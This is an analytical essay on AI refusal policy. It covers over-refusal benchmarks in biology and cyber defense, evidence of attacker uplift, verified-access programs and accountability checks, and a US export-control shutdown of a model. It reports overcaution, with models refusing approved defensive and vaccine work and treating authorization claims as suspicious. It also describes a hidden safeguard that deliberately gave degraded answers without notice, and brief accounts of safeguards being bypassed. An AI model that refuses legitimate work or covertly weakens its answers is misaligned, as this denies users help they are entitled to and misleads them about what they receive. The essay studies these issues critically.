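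J also weights the two kinds of error equally. In the invented threshold table from the first section, the loose, middle and strict settings would have J scores of about 0.90, 0.98 and 0.95. The middle setting scores highest whether the filter guards against an epidemic or a defaced website. A company that thinks one missed request could lead to thousands of deaths might reasonably choose the strict setting despite its lower score. But it would still have trouble justifying Opus 4.7's results if Opus 4.6's gave the same protection.

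### Hazards that look like ordinary research

Wintermute et al. (2026) tested requests whose danger is harder to see. Their benchmark, BioSecBench-Refusal, contains 61 routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that resemble real research but conceal a hazard. They ran it on 16 pairings of a model with software that lets the model carry out long tasks.

Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine work and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. Many of the combinations refused routine work at least as often as the hazards, so their J would be zero or negative. This is a very poor result for a safety filter, because it obstructs ordinary scientists and lets through much of what it is supposed to stop.

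LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* attributes part of the problem to safeguards that react to the surface wording of a request. Most refusals came from the providers' filters before the model began reasoning about the task. This left few cases in which the model itself decided whether to refuse, so the paper treats its estimates of how well models judge risk as preliminary.

Filters seem to account for most of Claude's refusals in RefusalBench too. The judges classified 99.8% of them as citing safety policy, which suggests that Claude returned a few standard messages rather than reasoning about each case. In a smaller follow-up, Weidener and colleagues told the models that the user was a credentialed biomedical researcher doing approved work. The two Claude models they tested still refused every borderline and dual-use prompt.

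Refusals also depend on the type of work. When the target was a harmless human protein, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict its structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Claude may therefore be nearly useless to someone who designs new proteins, even if a colleague who studies protein structure finds it quite usable.

### Whether a developer's country predicts refusals

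If governments were behind these refusals, models from the same country might refuse at similar rates. Weidener and colleagues compared ten American models with six Asian ones on the benign prompts, where the danger of the target couldn't explain a difference. They found no significant difference in refusal rates (p = 0.393). If American models had no real tendency to refuse more, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time.

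This result is a lack of evidence for a difference, which is much weaker than evidence of no difference. On a scale from −1 to 1, the estimated effect was −0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.57 to 0.40, so the data are compatible with a fairly large difference in either direction. Four of the ten American models came from Anthropic, so they largely reflect one company's policy. Weidener and colleagues say that the test was too weak to detect a moderate effect.

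Even a much larger sample would reveal little about state influence, because a government might pressure only one company, and two rival governments might want the same refusals. Protein design is also an unlikely place to find Chinese political control, since the national standard for chatbots doesn't mention it. Weidener and colleagues cite a study by Pan and Xu which found that Chinese models refused politically sensitive questions in Chinese far more often than other models did, but a state can control what models say about politics while letting companies decide what they say about proteins.

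The differences between models from the same country are more informative. Of the Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 refused none of the benign prompts and Kimi refused nearly all of them. If the Chinese government had a strict common rule on this kind of research, at least one of those companies would be ignoring it. The American models' refusal rates varied almost as much, from 0% to 76.6%.

### Refusals in a cyber defense contest

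In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2,390 prompts that the students wrote during the contest. It treats every refusal as a mistake because the organizers had approved the whole exercise.

The models refused 12.2% of the prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (configuring a computer so that it is harder to break into) and 34.3% of requests to analyze malicious software. They refused no requests to analyze logs, the records a system keeps of its own activity.

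The models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of other prompts. But they seem to react to a prompt's general resemblance to attacks, not just to individual keywords. Campbell and colleagues trained one program to predict refusals from these words and from claims of authorization, and it did little better than chance. Another program, which used a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning, predicted them well. Defenders can hardly avoid writing prompts that resemble attacks, because their work involves studying them.

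Students were refused more often when they said they were authorized (21.8%) than when they didn't (11.6%). The claim itself seems to have caused most of the gap, because the rate was only 13.7% when Campbell and colleagues tried the same tasks without it. Students may also have made the claim mostly when asking for something that sounded dangerous, which would explain part of the gap. The percentages imply that only about 140 of the 2,390 prompts contained the claim, so the size of its effect is uncertain.

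A model can reasonably give little weight to a claim it can't check. Treating the claim as grounds for suspicion is harder to defend, because it penalizes honest users for explaining themselves.

The overall refusal rate depends on software that searches for typical refusal phrases. In a check of 200 answers, the software counted 50% as refusals and human raters counted 35%. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but this doesn't quite follow. The reported rate of agreement implies that the software was wrong about roughly 35 of the 100 answers it flagged and missed about 5 real refusals among the other 100. Unflagged answers made up half of this sample, but in the full set they outnumber flagged ones by seven to one. If the same error rates held there, the missed refusals would roughly equal the wrongly flagged answers, and the true rate would still be about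 12%. The rates for individual tasks could be off by much more.

All three models date from 2024, which is a bigger limitation. Companies have since moved much of the blocking to separate classifiers, which they have revised several times. The study is good evidence that training can teach a model to confuse defense with attack, but its percentages don't describe any current product.

### What individual cases can show

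The mitochondria screenshot and the journalists' tests of questions about mRNA vaccines showed that Fable 5's first filter could block very elementary biology, but not how often it did. One outside tester tried 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard exam set. Fable 5 blocked all 15 on high-school biology, 11 of 15 on virology and none of the 15 on computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, so Fable 5's new filter was probably the cause. The computer security result is weak evidence about defenders' work, because exam questions are much further from an attack than the analysis of live malware is.

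In May 2026, before Fable 5 came out, a user in the forum thread *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk* reported that Claude accepted questions about hantavirus, a dangerous virus that people usually catch from rodents, but that the system flagged questions about developing a vaccine. The same thing happened in a new session, which suggests that the block wasn't a random glitch. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show how useful an answer to the vaccine question would have been to anyone.

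The stakes were higher for a researcher in Nigeria who was responding to a government call for vaccines against Lassa fever, a disease that regularly kills people there. The researcher wanted help comparing the genes of local virus strains to choose parts of the virus that a vaccine could teach the immune system to recognize. ChatGPT and Claude gave only limited help. The researcher used DeepSeek's help to design vaccine candidates for the laboratory.

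We don't know whether DeepSeek's help was any good, since the candidates still need testing. But the account suggests that refusals hinder some researchers more than others. A strict filter on questions about deadly viruses restricts research most where those viruses are common, and researchers there may also have fewer colleagues and less money to fall back on.

Security firms make similar complaints. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, even specialists whom a provider has verified may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says this matters because a suspected flaw may be unreachable in practice, and researchers usually have to try exploiting it to find out whether it is dangerous and whether a patch fixes it.

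Some firms have moved part of this work to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Chris Thompson, who runs the security firm RemoteThreat, says refusals are pushing law-abiding specialists toward Chinese models such as the GLM family. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense, another security firm, gives a different reason. His colleagues use local systems to look for vulnerabilities because an unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars, and they want to keep the details in-house. Crowdfense would presumably do this even if cloud models never refused, so refusals probably don't explain every such move.

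When Anthropic released the revised biology filter in August 2026, it acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development."

### How much a model would help an attacker

A refusal prevents harm only if the person would have used the answer to hurt someone and couldn't have managed as well without it. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from a model, beyond what other sources give. If a model provides no uplift, refusing prevents no harm, however frightening the question sounds.

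In April 2026, experts who test chatbots for AI companies told the New York Times that several chatbots had given them detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarizes their accounts. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one chatbot explained how to make a known pathogen resist treatment and described further steps he hadn't asked about. He thought the safeguards the company later added were insufficient.

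This is good evidence that some safeguards failed, but weaker evidence of uplift, because a beginner could not tell which advice was sound, as Relman could. Experts also told the Times that an attack would take considerable skill. Companies also disputed the danger. In Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*, Anthropic's Alex Sanderford says there is an "enormous difference" between plausible text and what someone would need to act.

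Four months later, Anthropic explained its restrictions on Fable 5 by saying that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Both statements may be true, because Fable 5 is newer than any model Sanderford could have been discussing in public. But Anthropic was assessing its own products both times, and each statement supported its position, which in April was a defense of the chatbots it sold and in August a defense of the limits it had put on one of them.

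Outside assessments are fewer, and they disagree. Futurism quotes a 2025 report in which RAND, an American research organization, concluded that models released in 2024 "can meaningfully contribute to biological weapons development" by guiding untrained people. A randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 is more direct, because it measured what people did in a laboratory. Its 153 participants, all novices, attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic material. Some could use language models, and the others had only the internet.

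About 5% of the people with models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without them. That is only four or five people in each group, so the trial couldn't have detected a moderate effect on completion. The people with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance.

The trial is a good reason to doubt that mid-2025 models could turn a beginner into a virologist. It is much less informative about Fable 5, which is a year newer. Also, Anthropic's main worry about Fable 5 concerned teams of experts, and a trial with novices can't test that.

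The safeguards make it harder for outsiders to check whether Fable 5 is dangerous enough to need them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate the model because the system refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators also held back their private test questions because Anthropic keeps prompts for 30 days.

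The evidence of uplift is clearer in cybersecurity. In Anthropic's Firefox test, the unrestricted model produced working attacks about ten times as often as the older fallback model. The company ran this test itself and on only one program, but the test measured finished attacks. Someone with a working exploit needs far less additional skill than someone with a written method for growing a virus, who must still do the laboratory work. But most exploits can do far less damage than an epidemic. The case for refusing exploit requests therefore depends on a likelier but usually much smaller harm than the case for refusing biology requests, which depends on a small and poorly measured chance of a catastrophe.

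### Documented misuse

The blocked accounts that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 are the closest thing to a record of what its biology safeguards have stopped. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company described five cases in which users got around its regional restrictions and hid the purpose of their research. In one, according to an NBC News report that Common Dreams quotes, researchers tried to use Claude for a grant application that proposed studying how to repeatedly mutate chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain.

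In every case, Anthropic suspected that the researchers had links to a government or military in a country where it doesn't allow Claude, that they had deliberately hidden their location and identity, or both. It did not say where they were. If its suspicions are right, capable institutions, and not just lone individuals, want this kind of help enough to deceive a company for it.

However, concealment is weaker evidence than it looks, because a scientist in a banned country has to hide their location to use Claude for anything, including work on a cure. Hiding the purpose of the work is more suspicious, but a scientist might also do that if they expect a filter to wrongly block a harmless project. Anthropic also chose which cases to publish and is the only source for what happened in them. Even if all five groups wanted a weapon, we can't tell how much the blocks delayed them, since a military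 laboratory has its own experts and can use other models.

### How long a refusal withholds anything

Once an open-weight model can do what a company's model refuses to do, the refusal no longer keeps that ability from anyone with the right hardware. The lag between the best restricted models and the best open-weight ones therefore roughly measures how long a refusal can work. In late 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated this lag at about three months on average, and the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to eight months. Both figures describe general ability, and the lag could be longer or shorter for exploits or virology.

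An open model with the same ability matters here only if it will answer harmful requests, and RefusalBench suggests that many would. The open-weight models Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.2 answered nearly all of its 15 openly harmful prompts. Weidener and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were correct, and a weak model's answers may be useless. But a later, more knowledgeable model that refused as rarely could give useful ones, and its developer couldn't recall it after people had downloaded it.

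A delay of a few months can help a lot in cybersecurity. If trusted defenders get a powerful model first, they can find flaws and release patches before attackers have anything comparable, although the owners of the software must then install the patches. A few months helps less in biology, because vaccines and systems for detecting outbreaks usually take years to build. Delay is most useful there if companies keep renewing it by restricting each new model. Each one starts with abilities that no open model has yet, so refusals could keep attackers permanently a few months behind the most advanced models, even though every particular ability eventually becomes widely available.

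The filter delays everyone it blocks equally. If open models lag by six months, a person planning an attack waits six months for one that can help, and so does a researcher working on Lassa fever, unless the company can tell them apart.

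## Notice, reasons, appeal and choice of provider

People whom a company wrongly delays can complain in public, and sometimes it works. Critics of a hidden restriction in Fable 5 got Anthropic to change it about a day after the model's release. Defenders of safety refusals see this as the main difference between a company and a censoring state. They argue that a company publishes its rules and tells users when it refuses them, and that users can criticize it, sue it or take their business elsewhere. A censoring state hides much of what it suppresses, controls the courts that might object, and can imprison people who complain.

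A strong argument against likening Anthropic to the Chinese government is that a security researcher who thinks the cyber filter is foolish can say so under her own name, and about the worst Anthropic can do in return is close her account.

The argument is weaker when the comparison is with a democratic government, which may also restrict dangerous information. Courts can strike down its restrictions, voters can replace the officials responsible, and public law usually makes agencies follow set procedures. None of this applies when Fable 5 refuses a request. Nobody elected the people who set its safety margin, and the First Amendment gives the user no claim against them. The user could try suing for breach of contract, but the claim would depend on terms that Anthropic wrote.

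Anthropic has been able to appeal a decision against it in ways that a penetration tester refused by Claude cannot. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the US Department of War labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to give the department full access to Claude. Anthropic petitioned against the label, the secretary rejected the petition, and the dispute headed for federal court.

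Those who defend the refusals can answer that customers discipline a company faster than courts discipline a government, but that depends on whether customers have anything better to switch to. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many cyber defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

### Six checks

People who call a company accountable may mean any of several things, and a company can do well on one and badly on another. Six of them are worth checking separately:

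- Published rule: the user can find out beforehand what the model will refuse.
- Notice: the user learns that a refusal has taken place.
- Reason: the user learns why, in enough detail to point out a mistake.
- Appeal: the user can ask someone to reconsider that refusal.
- Outside review: someone independent of the company or agency can overrule it.
- Exit: the user can lawfully get the same help elsewhere.

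In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code in April 2026 to find interesting patterns in some new options for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer does something like saving a change. The system blocked the request, and Helton received a notice that it "appears to violate our Usage Policy." The notice gave "violative cyber content" as the reason and linked to a form for Anthropic's verification program.

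So Helton got notice and a reason, but the reason only named a category. It didn't explain what in the request had triggered the block, which makes a mistake hard to point out. The wording is also harsher than it should be, since a block is poor evidence against the person who receives it. The form leads to a program where people apply for fewer blocks in future, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains. It isn't an appeal, because nobody reviews the original request about git hooks.

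### Fable 5's hidden restriction

Users who aren't told about a restriction don't know to ask for a reason, appeal or try another model. Users of Fable 5 got no notice of the hidden restriction that weakened its answers about AI development when it launched on June 9, 2026. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) gives building the infrastructure that trains large models as an example of such development.

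Anthropic had disclosed the rule in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, but it hid each use of it. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The harm to each person could still be considerable. An engineer who asks why a training run keeps failing may spend days acting on a deliberately poor answer, when an open refusal would have delayed her by only a minute.

Objections came within hours, including some from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion." Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it helped those who think AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while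 holding back everyone else who tried to do the same. Making the restriction visible addresses Lambert's complaint but not Howard's.

Anthropic had hidden the safeguard, but requests that trigger it now fall back openly to Opus 4.8, and developers who connect their own programs receive a reason. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard and its admission that this "was the wrong tradeoff."

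The explanation is plausible, because an attacker who sees a block knows that one wording has failed and can try others until one works. The company therefore has to make a visible safeguard more robust, which takes time and usually means blocking more harmless requests. A hidden safeguard can be narrow and affect very few innocent people, because attackers who don't know about it can't work out exactly what it blocks. Anthropic accordingly warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers, but it gave no figure.

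A visible safeguard is probably worth the extra false positives. A programmer who sees a wrongful block can rephrase the question or use another model, and outsiders can test how often such blocks happen. If the safeguard is hidden, only the company can check that its error rate is low.

Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category itself, but the company kept it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Anthropic gave two reasons. Its terms forbid customers to build competing AI systems with Claude, and it wants to stop foreign adversaries from eroding the American lead in chips and the software that runs them. A user who sees only "frontier AI development" in a notice can't tell whether the refusal is supposed to protect Anthropic's business or American security.

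This episode is still good evidence for the accountability argument, because public criticism changed the policy within about a day without a court order. But the critics were prominent, and Anthropic had just filed confidentially to go public. Biologists waited two months for a better filter. The delay doesn't show that Anthropic cared less about them, because building the filter was a harder technical job, but a lone vaccine researcher could hardly expect as much attention as Dean Ball.

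### Three restrictions compared

The table applies the checks to Anthropic's ordinary cyber refusals, China's rules for chatbots, and the 1979 injunction against *The Progressive*, a US security order that is documented from start to finish.

| Check | Anthropic's cyber refusals | China's chatbot rules | Injunction against *The Progressive* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule | Yes: Anthropic lists what each level of access allows | Yes, broadly: the national standard lists 31 risks but no events | Yes: Warren applied the Atomic Energy Act |
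| Notice | Yes, as Helton found, but Goldman reports the hidden exception for AI development | Often, though Noels and colleagues also found omissions, which carry no notice | Yes: the magazine argued its case in court |
| Reason | A category, in Helton's case | Often vague: DeepSeek told Noels and colleagues that it was "harmless" | Yes: Warren wrote an opinion |
| Appeal | Anthropic takes applications for wider access, which don't reopen a refusal | The Interim Measures require a complaints channel | Yes, to a higher court, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia recounts |
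| Outside review | Anthropic describes none for a refusal | The standard supports registration with the regulator, which wants the political refusals | Yes: Warren was an independent judge |
| Exit | Other companies' models, though Axios reports high refusal rates there too | Other registered chatbots, which face the same standard | Others soon published the information, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia |

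China's rules provide more accountability on paper than the accountability argument suggests. China publishes its standard, and its Interim Measures require companies to accept complaints and respond to them. But a company that agreed with a complaint about a refusal to discuss Tiananmen and let its model answer would risk its registration. A complaints channel is of little use to users if the company running it isn't free to admit the mistake.

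The injunction does best on reasons and review, but the magazine also faced punishment for contempt of court if it published anyway, and no user of Fable 5 does. American security restrictions don't always involve a judge, either. Under the encryption export rules, an agency decided whether to grant a license. Fletcher objected in her 1999 opinion that the rules set no firm deadline for an appeal within the government and barred courts from reviewing a refusal.

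Anthropic's weakest point is outside review, which Chinese users also lack in any useful form. Its advantage over the Chinese system is exit.

### Verified access

If a company won't reconsider a refusal, the user's best hope is often to apply for verified access. Verified access schemes check who a professional is and then loosen the filters for that person or organization.

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. It added levels of access in April, and Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which was then giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organizations. OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak. Anthropic merged its two schemes into one in October, and its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that its generally available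 models "block most cyber work."

| Level | Who can apply | What opens | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organizations, and individuals on a paid plan | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a flaw is real | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations only, for up to 75 people | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Offensive tests of critical infrastructure |
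| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations only, for up to 25 people | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids | Extortion, mass destruction of data and other acts banned at every level |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organizations, and adults on a paid plan | Defensive work with fewer refusals, mostly on older models | Specialized cyber models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses and similar organizations | Penetration testing, exploit development and a specialized cyber model | Use for outside customers, and the newest cyber model without separate approval |

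The access levels differ greatly in how much they block. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a company test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten multistage cyber operations five times each. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at various points, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Most of the Defense Access blocks were presumably intended, because that level isn't meant for running whole attacks. The test therefore doesn't show how often Defense Access blocks legitimate defensive work.

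An individual who wants Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI asks individuals for an identity check and a hardware security key, a small physical device used to sign in. Neither demand seems excessive for a professional. Organizations that want Red Team Access must provide more. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with certificates in offensive security, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

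Independent researchers who develop exploits are the most clearly left out, because both companies reserve that work for organizations. Such a researcher gains very little by switching from Anthropic to OpenAI. Someone who works alone and has OpenAI's lower level of access gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but not on the newer GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models.

Some organizations may be left out for reasons unrelated to their conduct. According to an October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel access. It also takes more care with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but an honest firm can't do much about its country's laws, and Anthropic doesn't list the countries that worry it.

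Others have trouble getting verified because they use a model through another company's product. In June 2026 a user who built security software with Cursor, a coding tool that runs other companies' models, complained in the forum thread *Cyber blocks* that Opus 4.8 had become almost unusable. Anthropic told the user, through its form, to ask Cursor, and Cursor replied that it was working on verification and would offer it to enterprise teams first. Anthropic now accepts applications through third-party platforms, but only if the platform takes part.

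A rejected applicant to Anthropic's program can apply again after seven days, which the company recommends when something has changed or the applicant has better evidence. Anthropic offers no separate appeal to a different reviewer. It can also narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI comes a little closer to offering an appeal against a single refusal, since it tells approved users to contact support with the details if the system unexpectedly blocks a clearly defensive request.

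Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't loosen Anthropic's biology filter. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to Opus-class models. The next month, Anthropic announced a biology access program developed with the US government. Anthropic says its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI admits that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers," but the program is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI. The Nigerian researcher working on Lassa fever would benefit only if their employer had such an agreement and passed OpenAI's review of its biosafety and security controls.

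### Remedy or license

Verified access can be seen as a remedy for false positives. Checking a penetration tester once, outside the conversation, gives the company context that the text of a request can't. If the checks are good, the company can block fewer requests without giving attackers more help.

The invented base-rate example gives an idea of the possible gain. There, the middle threshold blocked about 10,000 harmless requests and stopped 9.9 malicious ones. Suppose that verified professionals had sent 6,000 of the harmless requests and now get answers, while no attacker gets verified. About 4,000 harmless blocks remain, and the malicious share of all blocks becomes

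9.9 / (9.9 + 4,000) ≈ 0.0025,

or one in 400. That is a big improvement for the professionals. The students, hobbyists and journalists who make up much of the remainder are still overwhelmingly innocent, and they have no employer to vouch for them.

For them, verified access looks more like a license to ask questions. They have to prove their identity, describe their work and usually let the company keep their conversations before they can get an explanation of how an attack works. Anthropic and the US government together review every applicant for the highest level of access. People may also hesitate to investigate something that would embarrass the company or the government when either might learn of it. A journalist who studies police hacking tools, for example, would have good reason to.

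Both descriptions are accurate. A license can be a sensible remedy, as it is for people who buy explosives. This one is much milder than the old licensing of printing presses, because going without it is legal.

It is fairer to ask how well the license is run. When American courts review a government's licensing of speech, they look for whether the decision comes within a short, fixed period, whether a court can promptly review it, and whether the government has to justify a refusal. Fletcher applied this test to the encryption rules. A company doesn't have to pass it, but it is a useful comparison. Anthropic aims to decide Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though Red Team decisions currently take longer. It does quite well on time but badly on the other two points, because the applicant has to justify access and no independent body reviews a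 rejection.

### Rules that an outsider could audit

An independent reviewer would need a rule to apply. Irregular, an AI security company, proposes one for cyber requests in *Same Request, Different Outcome*, which the UK's AI Security Institute partly funded. The paper starts from two prompts that ask a model to do the same things, including extracting secrets from a cloud system and deleting its audit logs. Three leading models refused one prompt and complied with the other, and the only relevant difference was the user's claimed intent.

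Irregular would ignore such claims and judge the technical content. Experts rate each request low, moderate or high on five points:

- Offensive action contribution: how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying.
- Offensive risk: how likely and how severe the harm would be if the user were an attacker.
- Technical complexity: how much expertise the answer would supply.
- Defensive benefit: how much the answer would improve someone's security.
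- Expected frequency for legitimate users: how often honest people ask for this sort of thing.

A company then turns the ratings into a rule. One very strict example allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate, so only two of the nine possible combinations of those ratings pass. The request about secrets and logs fails because the experts rated its risk moderate and its defensive benefit limited. A penetration tester's request with a high benefit and a moderate risk also fails. Irregular itself warns that such a strict rule would probably block many legitimate requests, and describes more flexible rules that use all five ratings.

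The main advantage is that people could dispute the result. A company could tell a tester that it refused a request because it rated the risk as moderate, and the tester could explain why the risk should be rated low. An auditor could take a sample of refusals, have other experts rate them without seeing the company's ratings, and count the disagreements. Helton's notice about "violative cyber content" contains nothing comparable for an auditor to check.

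But the ratings are still opinions, as Irregular acknowledges, and two competent experts may disagree about how much a tool helps defenders. A real system would also have to produce the ratings automatically, so the classifier's mistakes would reappear as wrong ratings. The framework judges each prompt separately, so an attacker could divide an operation into harmless-looking pieces. Publishing a precise rule would also help attackers find its limits, which is the reason Anthropic gave for hiding the AI development safeguard. A company could reduce that risk by publishing the five points and giving the exact thresholds only to auditors.

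A company can ignore what users claim about themselves and still offer verified access, since checking someone's job is different from taking their word for it. It could use the content ratings to decide which requests need verification, and answer the rest for anyone.

### The UN Guiding Principles

International human rights treaties bind states, but in 2011 the UN Human Rights Council also endorsed a set of expectations for companies, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The principles create no new legal obligations. Under them, every company should avoid causing or contributing to violations of internationally recognized rights, which include the right to seek information. A company should assess how its work affects people's rights, consult those affected, act on what it learns, track the results and report on them. If it has caused harm, it should help put that right.

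The principles don't clearly favor answering more questions. People have a right to life as well as a right to information, and a company that helped someone release a virus would contribute to a far worse violation than one that refused to help a vaccine researcher. Under the principles, a company that can't address every risk at once should start with the most severe risks and those where delay would make the harm irreversible. This supports a strict filter on biology more than one on website vandalism.

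The principles set a higher standard for how Anthropic treats the people it refuses. The company consulted outside experts before it revised the biology filter and has published how far blocks fell in its own tests, which partly meets that standard. But the principles also call for a complaints process that people know about and can use, with clear steps, a rough timetable and enough information to take part on fair terms. A form for verified access doesn't provide this for a student who has a legitimate question but no professional status to verify.

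The official commentary on the principles adds that a company can't legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide its outcome alone. It recommends that the two sides try to reach agreement through dialogue, and that an independent third party rule on the complaint if a ruling is needed. Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn the company's decisions to remove posts, is one attempt at independent review. A similar body for AI refusals could hear a complaint from a vaccine researcher, see the classifier's rules in confidence and tell the company to change them.

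## When a government helps to set the limits

No independent body can order Anthropic to change a classifier, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department, acting on national security grounds, got it to change one. Fable 5 blocked more requests afterward.

### From launch to shutdown and back

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that invited AI developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Anthropic says it spent the weeks before Fable 5's launch testing the model's safeguards with American and British officials. A person close to the company says in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that the government approved the launch. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure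 providers.

Researchers at Amazon then reported a gap in Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and their report reached the government. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give foreign nationals access to either model without a license. Bloomberg (2026) reported that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country.

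Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it would obey, but that one narrow gap was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company argued that new releases would essentially stop if the government held every developer to that standard.

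Within three days, more than 80 security executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. CyberScoop reported that they considered Anthropic's models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" compared with others they used every day. According to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026), they also warned that taking such a tool from defenders was dangerous while America's adversaries were advancing. The signers had an interest in getting the model back, but they were well placed to compare it with its competitors.

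After two weeks of talks, Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes his June 26 letter, which dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 when the users belonged to listed organizations. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government could choose who used it.

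On June 30 the department lifted the remaining controls. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to tell it about malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the new classifier, which Anthropic says flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

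### The government's reasons

In his June 12 letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Bloomberg nonetheless reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions, and Anthropic complained that he hadn't specified the concern. These accounts are compatible, because an official can say who might misuse a model without saying how or giving evidence.

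David Sacks, who also calls Fable 5's refusals censorship, gave a much fuller defense of the order, which the newsletter thezvi quotes at length. He said Fable 5 is Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, people who shouldn't have Mythos's hacking abilities get them. According to Sacks, a partner both sides trusted had found a way past the guardrails, and the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused, and that the administration then issued the order reluctantly, hoping for a quick fix. He denied any connection with the company's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon, and he found it strange that a company known for its safety warnings would call the problem minor.

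The best argument for the government starts from Anthropic's own decision that the model was too dangerous to sell to the public without safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if people could easily get around those safeguards, Fable 5 might pose the kind of national security risk that would justify intervention with any other technology.

Anthropic answered that the gap didn't give access to anything special. It later tested eight other models on the one finding that included a demonstration of an attack, and all eight reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. This is good evidence that the Amazon researchers hadn't obtained a dangerous ability, but weaker evidence that nobody could have gone further by the same method, because Fable 5 without its safeguards is far more capable than Haiku. An official who saw a small gap on June 12 could therefore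 reasonably have worried about a larger one.

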